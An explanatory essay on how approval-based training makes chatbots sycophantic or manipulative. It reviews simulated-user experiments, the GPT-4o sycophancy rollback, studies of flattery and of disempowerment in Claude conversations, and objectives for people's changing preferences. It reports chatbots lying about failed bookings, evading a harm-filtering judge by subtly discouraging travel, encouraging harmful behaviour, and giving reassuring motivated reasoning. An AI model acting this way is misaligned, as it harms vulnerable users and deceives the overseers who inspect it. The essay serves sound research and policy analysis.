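Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

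The tests were poor at detecting the targeted behaviour anyway. Chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users often scored no worse than the original model, and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users was indistinguishable from it. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the targeted behaviour.

The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

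In the booking setting, the judge detected the lies, so the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist, but may never learn that the chatbot mentioned the weather to discourage them.

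The judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations in the therapy setting, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline cases to encourage harmful behaviour. Each case seemed acceptable by itself, but the replies with good ratings tended to encourage such behaviour, and training strengthened that tendency.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The team calls this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. But it suggests that an inspector who reads a chatbot's stated reasons could be reassured even when its advice is harmful.

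### Simulated users and real ones

The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward bad behaviour, so their experiment shows that training finds such a weakness when it exists, but not how common it is. Williams and colleagues reply that it needn't be common, since 2% of users was enough. That is a fair point, but real vulnerable users would also have to be identifiable from what they write and rate responses often enough to affect training, and companies usually combine user ratings with other signals.

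The size of the model doesn't seem to explain the result. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as the Llama model. To test for long-term strategies, the team tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, but the training became unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two. The prediction that a long horizon makes it worthwhile for a system to influence users is therefore still largely untested in chatbots.

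Williams and colleagues didn't use real people, partly because that would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. At about the same time, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues did test people, and found that RLHF could teach language models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users. A model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on most evaluators, whereas a user's messages show which tricks might work on them.

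In later work, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained language models to be warm and empathetic and found that the models became less reliable and more sycophantic. They trained for warmth rather than approval, but users tend to like warmth, so a company could produce the same side effect by making its product warmer.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update whose training reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was similar to what Williams and colleagues had done in simulation, but with a commercial chatbot. OpenAI, which soon withdrew the update, found that besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

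The update also included newer data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes combined to cause this by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

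In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while predicted thumbs-ups score them 0.2 and 0.7. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.78. If it counts for 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.76. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer training favours, even when the scores from each signal stay the same.

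OpenAI had several chances to notice before the launch:

- Its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the model in a comparison with the old one and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

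The company launched the update because users had responded well in a trial, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check for this fault because it measured thumbs-ups, choices between answers and patterns of use, which were much the same as what the new training signal rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on it. The testers' unease was more useful because it didn't depend on how users responded.

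By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up data. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* includes a reaction from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that including such data at all was risky.

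This is the best public example of the predicted failure in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, and the company did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. No one measured whether users' opinions or values changed during those few days.

### Flattery in the middle of a quarrel

An experiment can measure how sycophantic answers affect the people who read them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The paper calls such endorsement social sycophancy, to distinguish it from agreeing with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France.

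Cheng and colleagues found that human answers to ordinary requests for advice endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and that the models did so 48% more often. The 48% appears to mean percentage points, since it is measured as a difference from the human rate. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest plans, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

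Those percentages count only the answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For the harmful plans, a typical model took a clear side on about 1,430 of 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one plan in ten. This is much lower than 47%, but still a lot of approval for forgery and lying. It may also understate how much approval people perceive, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral answers as approval.

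The models date from 2025 or earlier, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported testing them in a preprint that October. The preprint included two experiments with 1,604 people. The published version adds a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, they remembered a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the differences, in points on a seven-point scale, between participants who got the sycophantic version and those who got the disapproving one.

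| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. In messages to the other person, 75% of people who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

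Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it objective or fair when it had only agreed with them. Whether the style was warm or neutral did not affect how far people's judgement shifted. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but did not affect the shift in their judgement either.

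The experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Someone who talked to no one might have ended up anywhere between the two groups. In the live chats, no independent person judged who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right, and the disapproving chatbot would have given them worse advice. The smaller effect in the live chats is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the larger effects in imagined disputes.

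Even so, the experiments, unlike the GPT-4o episode, show people giving higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologise. If a man who has quarrelled with his sister gives such an answer a thumbs-up, a company that trains on his rating will get more answers like it. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, and they measured intentions straight after the conversation. Feeling more justified in one dispute is also not a change in what someone values.

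### Distortion in real conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in ordinary use by studying 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarize common patterns. In a validation set, over 95% of the main model's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

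Sharma and colleagues say that a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

- *Reality distortion*: a chatbot convinces her that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- *Value judgement distortion*: she knows the facts but gives in to the chatbot's view that economic needs should come first.
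- *Action distortion*: she still wants to protect the forest, but she lets the chatbot write her public comment and it doesn't express her position.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, such as a user asking the chatbot to decide whether they are a good person. They counted actual distortion only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user regretting a message they had sent.

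Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Each of the other two appeared more often than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than when they discussed software (below 1%).

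In some severe cases, Claude told users that they were right about being under surveillance, or that they were prophets. It also labelled people's partners as narcissistic or abusive, and wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word. Claude rarely fabricated claims. More often, users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built on the answer and asked again.

Users often asked for these verdicts and scripts, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to defer. Someone who dreads writing to their landlord may be glad to be given a letter, and if it says what they mean, they have lost nothing. Potential for distortion is therefore a sign of risk, and many of the counted conversations may have done no harm.

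The study found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of the conversations sampled, actualised action distortion in 0.018%, and no cases of actualised value judgement distortion. These figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

### Why ratings rose before regret and fell after it

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. When there were signs that distortion had already happened, the ratings differed by kind.

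| Kind of distortion | Potential only | Already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

Much of this contrast comes from how the researchers recognised actualised distortion. For value judgements and actions, the signs often included regret, such as users saying "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. People who have just complained about advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. For reality distortion, the sign could be that the user had acted on a false belief. Most of these users still believed it, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied.

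The low ratings therefore show only that users object to distorted values once they have noticed them, not that users can generally detect them. A company that asked for ratings a week later might learn about the messages people wished they hadn't sent, but it would still get praise from people who had come to believe in a conspiracy, and presumably from people whose values had changed so thoroughly that they approved of the result.

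The comparison has other weaknesses. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for reassurance might give more thumbs-ups whatever they are told. The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion also rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. New Claude models had appeared shortly before, but the people giving feedback may also have changed.

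### A test of a reward model

Companies can train on signals other than raw thumbs-ups, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead a chatbot to disempower the user, for example by asking it to make a moral decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 32 answers to each prompt.

The researchers picked a random sample of these answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The larger the sample, the more the chosen answer depends on how the reward model scores answers. Disempowering answers would become more common among those chosen if the reward model tended to score them higher than other answers, and rarer if it tended to score them lower.

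Neither happened to any great extent. The reward model didn't favour disempowering answers as strongly as users' own ratings seemed to, so training on a broader standard than approval may remove some of the pressure towards them. But it didn't reliably penalise them either, so training on it would do little to stop a chatbot that already gave such answers. The test was limited because the prompts were unusually likely to draw out disempowering answers, the model that classified the answers was inconsistent, and choosing the best of 32 answers usually optimises less strongly for a reward model's score than full training does.

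Most studies, including this one, look at single replies or short exchanges. A chatbot that politely disagrees once might give in when the user keeps insisting. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy under this kind of pressure over many turns, which is closer to how the most troubling conversations with Claude developed. The scores that Cheng and colleagues reported for 2025's models are no substitute for running such tests on this year's models, because companies have changed both their training and their launch checks since the GPT-4o episode.

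### The experiment nobody has run

Researchers would have to establish three links to show that a deployed system changes people's values because of its training. Training on approval would have to cause the system's behaviour, the behaviour would have to change users' values, and the changed users would have to give the system more reward. Each study covers only part of this chain. Williams and colleagues showed that training caused the behaviour, but only with simulated users. Cheng and colleagues studied real people, but the researchers themselves set the chatbot to be sycophantic.

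Chatbots could also learn flattery from the text they are first trained on, which makes the link between approval training and flattery less certain. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the sycophancy in existing models comes from reinforcement learning. In GPT-4o's case, the initial text is unlikely to be the only source, because the sycophancy increased after an update that changed the model's training. However, the update changed several things at once, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

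Even less is known about the effect on values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper, models a population whose assistants pull them towards the values that the assistants have recorded for them. If a user's values are $V$ and the assistant's record of them is $M$, the assistant changes the user's values at each step by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(M - V)$$

The strength of the pull toward the record is α. If α is 0.1, a user whose values have moved away from the record moves a tenth of the way back at each step, before social pressure and other influences are applied. The values of α are chosen to explore what would happen to a society, and aren't estimated from real users. α could be close to zero for most people and much larger for someone who consults a chatbot about every decision.

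A company could test the whole chain by running a long randomised study. It would track users' values on two versions of its chatbot, identical except that only one was trained on users' ratings. It would also check whether users whose values had changed gave higher ratings or used the chatbot more. If the existing product learned from ratings, the study wouldn't make anyone's chatbot more manipulative, because the new version would be the one trained without ratings. OpenAI already compares versions on small groups of users before a launch, so the main additions would be a questionnaire about values and enough time for those values to change.

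## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

If a system can change what people say they want, its developers have to decide which of a person's changing preferences it should follow. For example, Alice might ask her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later ask it for a burger. The assistant will go against one of her requests whether it helps her get the burger or refuses.

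The AI can't treat Alice's earlier request as out of date, because the request was about evenings like this one. She expected to want a burger and asked for help resisting. But since then she may have learned, for example, that her latest blood tests were normal, or decided that the diet is making her miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose for such cases. The objectives differ mainly in which state of mind's scores count. Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to step *t*. Alice starts in state $\theta_0$, is in state $\theta_t$ at step *t*, and ends in state $\theta_H$.

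### Alice now, earlier and afterwards

An obvious choice is to let Alice decide as she is now. She is the one who will eat the burger or go without it, and she knows more about her life today than she did last month. Over a longer period, this gives the real-time objective:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$$

This objective favours converting Bob to conspiracy theories, because the system can influence who will do the scoring. A myopic version, which maximises only $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ at each step, avoids this but still serves clickbait, and it is bad at anything whose benefits take time to appear.

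The assistant could instead keep to what Alice wanted at the start:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$$

She gave that instruction when she was calm and thinking about her health. People have long bound themselves like this, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The drawback is reward lock-in, since the assistant would still refuse her in ten years, well after she had recovered.

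A third possibility is to judge everything by what Alice thinks at the end:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

One option is to count only a person's final preferences, since people often see their choices more clearly in hindsight. But this objective gives a system even more reason to influence people than real-time reward does. Under real-time reward, converting Bob takes three steps to score better than inaction. If only the final Bob's scores count, it takes one, because the converted Bob gives that step 100, while the original Bob would have given inaction 10. The assistant that soothes Alice until she is happy with her fast food also scores well. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

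### Derek the poet

These objectives lead to different treatment of Derek, who longs for a poet's life that he would hate. In an example with invented numbers, an assistant can either encourage him to write for ten years or leave him alone. If encouraged, he spends the first year getting started, which scores zero. Before he becomes a poet, he would give each later year as a poet a score of 10, but once he is one, he gives it −10. He scores ordinary life at zero in either case. If the encouragement stops, he gives up poetry and starts longing for it again.

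| What the assistant does | Scored by the original Derek | Scored by Derek at the time | Scored by the final Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages him throughout | 90 | −90 | −90 |
| Encourages him, then lets him quit at the very end | 90 | −90 | 90 |

The best policy by the original Derek's scores is still to push him into poetry, but the best policy by the final Derek's scores is stranger. The assistant keeps him writing through years that he hates, then lets him quit in time to look back on them as the fulfilment of his dream. Carroll and colleagues find this same policy in their own version of the example.

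The real-time objective is the only one that leaves Derek alone, but it is also the one that converts Bob. So a designer who picks an objective because it works well for one of them will get the other wrong.

Someone could defend making Derek a poet. His ambition never depended on whether it would make him happy, and plenty of people are proud of work they disliked doing. If achieving what someone set out to do makes their life go better, nine miserable years might be worth it. But the assistant would have to overrule him every morning for nine years, and he had never tried being a poet when he formed the ambition.

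### The person Alice would have become anyway

Another approach is to score each step by the preferences Alice would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing:

$$\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)$$

This avoids holding Alice to the resolutions she made in a single month. If she would have relaxed her diet within a year, the assistant becomes less strict too. The assistant also can't raise its score by making her easier to please, because her changed preferences count only if she would have developed them anyway.

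However, people don't always improve when left alone. If Alice would have gone back to eating badly and stopped caring, the assistant would serve that Alice's preferences. The objective doesn't rule out influence either. Without an assistant, Derek would still long to be a poet, so his natural self gives the same scores as his original self, and the assistant pushes him into poetry.

Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a stricter objective. It adds up real-time scores but allows only policies that leave a person's states of mind exactly as likely as they would have been if the system had done nothing. This protects both Bob and Derek. It would also rule out a therapist who helps a patient stop dreading other people, since the patient wouldn't have changed that way without help.

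### An idealised self

Alice's requests might both be poor guides to what she would want if she understood her situation perfectly. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should aim at humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, could think faster and had become more like the people they wish to be. He was writing about humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to one person. They call the result privileged reward, because one state of mind, θ*, does all the scoring:

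$$\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$$

An idealised Alice is an appealing judge because neither hunger nor flattery would affect her. She would know what each burger does to her heart and how much she would miss burgers if she gave them up.

Nobody can ask the idealized Alice what she wants, though. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who defended a similar standard for ethics, thought that an ideal observer would have to know everything and be able to imagine every experience. The idealized Alice's wishes are also hard to infer from the real Alice's choices, because different combinations of goals and mistakes can explain the same behaviour.

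Some AI safety researchers have suggested a more modest idealisation, in which a simulated person thinks things over in safe and familiar surroundings, protected from manipulation. But someone who reasons from a safe place can miss what experience would have taught them. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people, but quickly changed his mind after volunteering to undergo it. Defenders reply that the simulated person could choose to have such experiences when they felt ready. But the simulated person might refuse, to spare themselves, even if the real person's decision depended on knowing what the experience was like.

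Picking θ* is also a moral choice. A designer who decided that Derek's longing expressed his true self would make him a poet, and the result would be just as miserable.

### Changes that no version would reject

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective of their own that avoids choosing between versions of a person. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the system could bring about scores it at least as high as inaction:

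$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score that a person in state θ would expect to give the policy. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it couldn't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call the full objective ParetoUD.

In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would end up preferring whichever career Taylor had chosen, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career, even though this will change what Taylor wants. It might also suggest a healthier burger to Alice, if both the dieting Alice and the hungry Alice would prefer that to having no assistant.

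The objective gives every version of a person a veto, which makes it very cautious. An AI personal trainer could never nudge the tired Diana off her couch, because she objects, although the energetic Diana would be grateful. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because a system that can change people in more ways can bring about more versions of them, each with a veto. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

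### How the eight objectives compare

The table shows the policy that each objective favours for Bob, Derek and a trusting news reader who enjoys clickbait at first but later stops trusting the feed. Bob starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. Where several policies tie for best, Carroll and colleagues list the least desirable one.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | News reader |
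|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Myopic | The person now, for one step | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait until trust is gone |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Final | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him, then let him quit | News |
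| Natural shifts | The person without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Privileged | One chosen version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

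The last column shows an odd effect of scoring by the reader's original preferences. The reader initially prefers clickbait to news, so the system keeps serving clickbait long after the reader has stopped trusting it.

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harm in all three cases, and both do so by recommending inaction every time (ordinary news counts as inaction here). Each of the others favours unwanted influence in at least one case, though privileged reward can avoid this if its designer happens to choose the right version. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to accept either some risk of bad influence or a system that may do very little.

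These examples are tiny, and the researchers built them to make the objectives fail. They prove that each failure is possible, but not that it is common. The researchers also acknowledge that they used their own judgement to decide which results are undesirable.

A cleverer formula might not help, since Bob's and Diana's cases have the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that might face either of them. If it should follow the original Bob's preferences but the changed Diana's, any rule that uses only the numbers will be wrong about one of them, because it must treat both alike. A critic could reply that the numbers leave out morally relevant facts, such as whether the person was deceived. Carroll and colleagues agree but doubt that designers could collect every such fact in practice. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, usually without any theory, and this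 gives the researchers some hope that AI systems could behave acceptably too.

### The case for taking people at their word

Several of these objectives would let an assistant refuse Alice's request because another version of her would not want it. An anti-paternalist would say that nobody, including a developer, is entitled to do that to a competent adult. The burger is legal and the risk is mainly hers. The developer has never met her, has its own commercial interests, and would be imposing one theory of what people really want on millions of users, who can't vote the developer out if the theory is wrong.

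Economists have had a similar argument about nudges. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler want policymakers to steer people towards what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They say this makes people better off by their own standards. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that such preferences may not exist. They are mainly concerned with measuring welfare and take no position on how paternalistic governments should be. But if they are right, a developer can't justify refusing Alice by claiming to know her underlying preferences.

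One of their examples is an experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when someone chooses seems a bad reason to want a different snack next week. But we can't tell from the inconsistency whether choosing an apple or choosing a chocolate bar was the mistake.

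Infante and colleagues then imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every available piece of information. He knows precisely how good the fruit is for him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, even a perfect reasoner like him might take whichever is at the front because he feels drawn to it, and he would break no rule of good reasoning by doing so.

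If a rational person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be odd to describe that ranking as what Joe wanted all along.

The statistician Leonard Savage did something similar when he noticed that two of his own choices between gambles broke the principles of his theory of rational choice. He redescribed the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, asked himself what he preferred in that version, and reversed one of the choices. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that his method gave the only correct answer. The same doubt applies to an idealised Alice, whose conclusions might depend on which considerations she happened to think through first.

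Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easy to identify. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, it is safe to assume she wanted to pay less. An assistant can point out the mistake without a theory of her deeper self. The burger case is different because health and pleasure cannot be measured on a common scale.

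*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purified preferences by arguing that the idea doesn't need a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. A planner could then look for a coherent set of preferences without supposing that anyone already holds it. This makes the idea less mysterious, but there may be several coherent sets. Alice, for example, could be consistent by always refusing burgers or by always allowing them.

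The argument against hidden preferences also weakens one defence of obeying Alice's latest request, which is that ordering a burger reveals what she truly prefers. An anti-paternalist has to argue instead that she has a right to decide, whether or not she decides well. That is a respectable moral claim, but it doesn't settle which of her decisions to follow, since she was also a competent adult when she asked the assistant to refuse.

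### Whether a system that shapes preferences can defer to them

Thoma (2020), discussing a book by Sugden, asks how welfare economics can remain anti-paternalist when people's choices vary with irrelevant features of the context. Sunstein and Thaler think it can't. In their example, a cafeteria director has to arrange the food somehow, and the arrangement affects what customers take. If she wants to give them what they would have chosen anyway, she can't work out what that is, because their choices depend on how she arranges the food.

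The point seems even stronger for AI systems, because a feed or companion chatbot can affect what someone wants for years, while a cafeteria affects lunch. A company that says it only gives people what they want is partly deferring to itself if its product helped create those wants.

This is a good reply to a company that maximises clicks and then cites the clicks as proof that it respects its users. But it doesn't follow that the company may decide what people should want. Infante and colleagues point out that Sunstein and Thaler's standard needs preferences that don't depend on context. If purified preferences also vary with how options are displayed, the director has no better guide than before.

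It also matters how a system shapes people. The cafeteria director has to put something at the front, but she could arrange the food alphabetically or let customers rearrange the counter, instead of testing layouts to find the one that makes them crave cake. An AI developer could likewise build a system that does what people ask without training it to change what they ask for next. That version of deference protects the original Bob, because he declines conspiracy theories and so is never shown any.

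This approach has two weaknesses. First, if something else has already converted Bob, the assistant will reinforce his beliefs, though a consistent anti-paternalist would accept this as Bob's right. Second, even an assistant with no incentive to change people will change some of them by accident, as the myopic feed does when it disillusions its readers. The objection to deference is therefore strongest where a system has a large effect on what people want, and it hardly applies when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

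### Sharing the decision between selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew looks for a compromise between a person's past, present and future preferences. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he asks which values people should use for decisions that may change their values, such as emigrating or becoming a parent. He had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he came to think he should treat himself as a group of selves with different values. *Dementia, decision making and changing selves* traces this idea partly to Parfit's view of what a person is.

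On Pettigrew's account, a person should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. The woman from the earlier example rates her childless life at 7 and parenthood at 5, but as a parent she would rate them at 4 and 9. Suppose, for simplicity, that she considers only these two selves, giving her present self a weight of *w* and her future self a weight of 1 − *w*. Parenthood then scores 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*), and staying childless scores 7*w* + 4(1 − *w*). Parenthood scores higher if *w* is below 5/7, or about 0.71. She can therefore give her present self much more weight than her future self and still decide to have the child.

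This requires the two selves to use the same scale, so that a 9 from the parent means as much as a 9 from the woman she is now. It also leaves her to choose the weights, which is less troubling than having a company choose them for her.

A system that can create new versions of a person could also abuse the method. Suppose developers weighted each version of Bob by how long he exists. If the system converts him at the first of ten steps, the original Bob gets a tenth of the weight and the converted Bob gets nine tenths. The original would score the ten conspiracy theories at −1,000 and the converted Bob at 1,000, for a weighted average of 800. Leaving him alone scores 100, so the method favors converting him, even though the system itself created the version of Bob who outweighs the original.

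Developers could give less weight to selves that a system had produced by illegitimate means. But they would first need an account of legitimate value change, so Pettigrew's averaging method can't replace such an account. The method may suit changes whose legitimacy nobody disputes, such as those that come from choosing between two honest careers.

### What experiments could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could ask people like Alice to set rules for their assistants, then ask them at different times of day, and again a year later, whether they are glad the assistant kept to the rules. Obeying the earlier instructions would be easier to defend if most people still endorsed them when no longer hungry, and harder if most had changed their minds for good reasons. A comparison group without the assistant would show how people's preferences develop on their own,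 which researchers need to know to apply the natural-shifts objective.

Experiments could also test a small part of the case for idealised preferences. Researchers could give people the same arguments and information about a difficult choice in different orders, with plenty of time to think. If people reached the same conclusion whatever the order, there would be more reason to believe that reflection leads to a definite answer. If the order made a lasting difference, a developer who claimed to know what someone would want on reflection would have to specify the order.

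No empirical result would settle how much the tired Diana's objection should count against the energetic Diana's gratitude, whether Derek's life goes better if he achieves his ambition or if he enjoys his days, or whether a competent adult may bind her later self. These are moral questions, and people who agreed on every measurement could still answer them differently. If a survey found that nine in ten people were grateful for being refused a burger, a developer would still have to decide what to do about the tenth.

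## Training methods meant to prevent manipulation

Developers can try to stop a system from manipulating Alice without first deciding which of her preferences should count. They could limit how far the system changes people, or train it so that it gains nothing by changing them. They could also collect better evidence of what people want, or rely less on preferences altogether. Researchers have proposed methods of each kind but have tested few of them on people. The simpler measures have known weaknesses. A system trained to consider only short-term results can still learn to produce clickbait, and chatbots trained on filtered data sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

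### Penalising changes in preferences

A company usually finds out how a new feed affects its users by releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting the effect beforehand and training the recommender to avoid suspicious changes. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose.
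2. Train a model to infer each person's preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the model looks for ones that would explain the person's choices, using the exponential formula for noisy choice.
3. Let the new recommender pick items for a simulated user, predict what the user would choose, add that choice to the record and repeat. Many such runs show where the user's preferences would probably go.
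4. Compare the result with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers have some reason to trust.
5. Penalise the recommender during training for departing from them.

The researchers use two safe shifts: no change from the user's initial preferences, and the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random. Ideally they would compare against a person who could see and consider everything available. No such person exists, but picking items at random at least stops the recommender from steering the user's preferences.

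The penalty works by scoring each item three times. Let $x_t$ be the item the user chooses at step *t*, $u_t$ the user's preferences by then, $u_0$ their initial preferences and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ the preferences they would have had with random items. With equal weights, training maximises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t \;+\; x_t\cdot u_0 \;+\; x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

where each product is the value of the item to someone with those preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has come to value outrage videos at 9, but would have valued them at −4 originally and −2 after random items. The total is 3. A cookery video that scores 5, 4 and 4 has a total of 13. A recommender that counted only the user's present preferences would show the outrage video.

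Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. These tastes started close together, and users' choices were more predictable in some parts of the circle than in others, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting tastes toward the more predictable parts. The table shows total scores over a run of recommendations.

| Scored by | Myopic | Long horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
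|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

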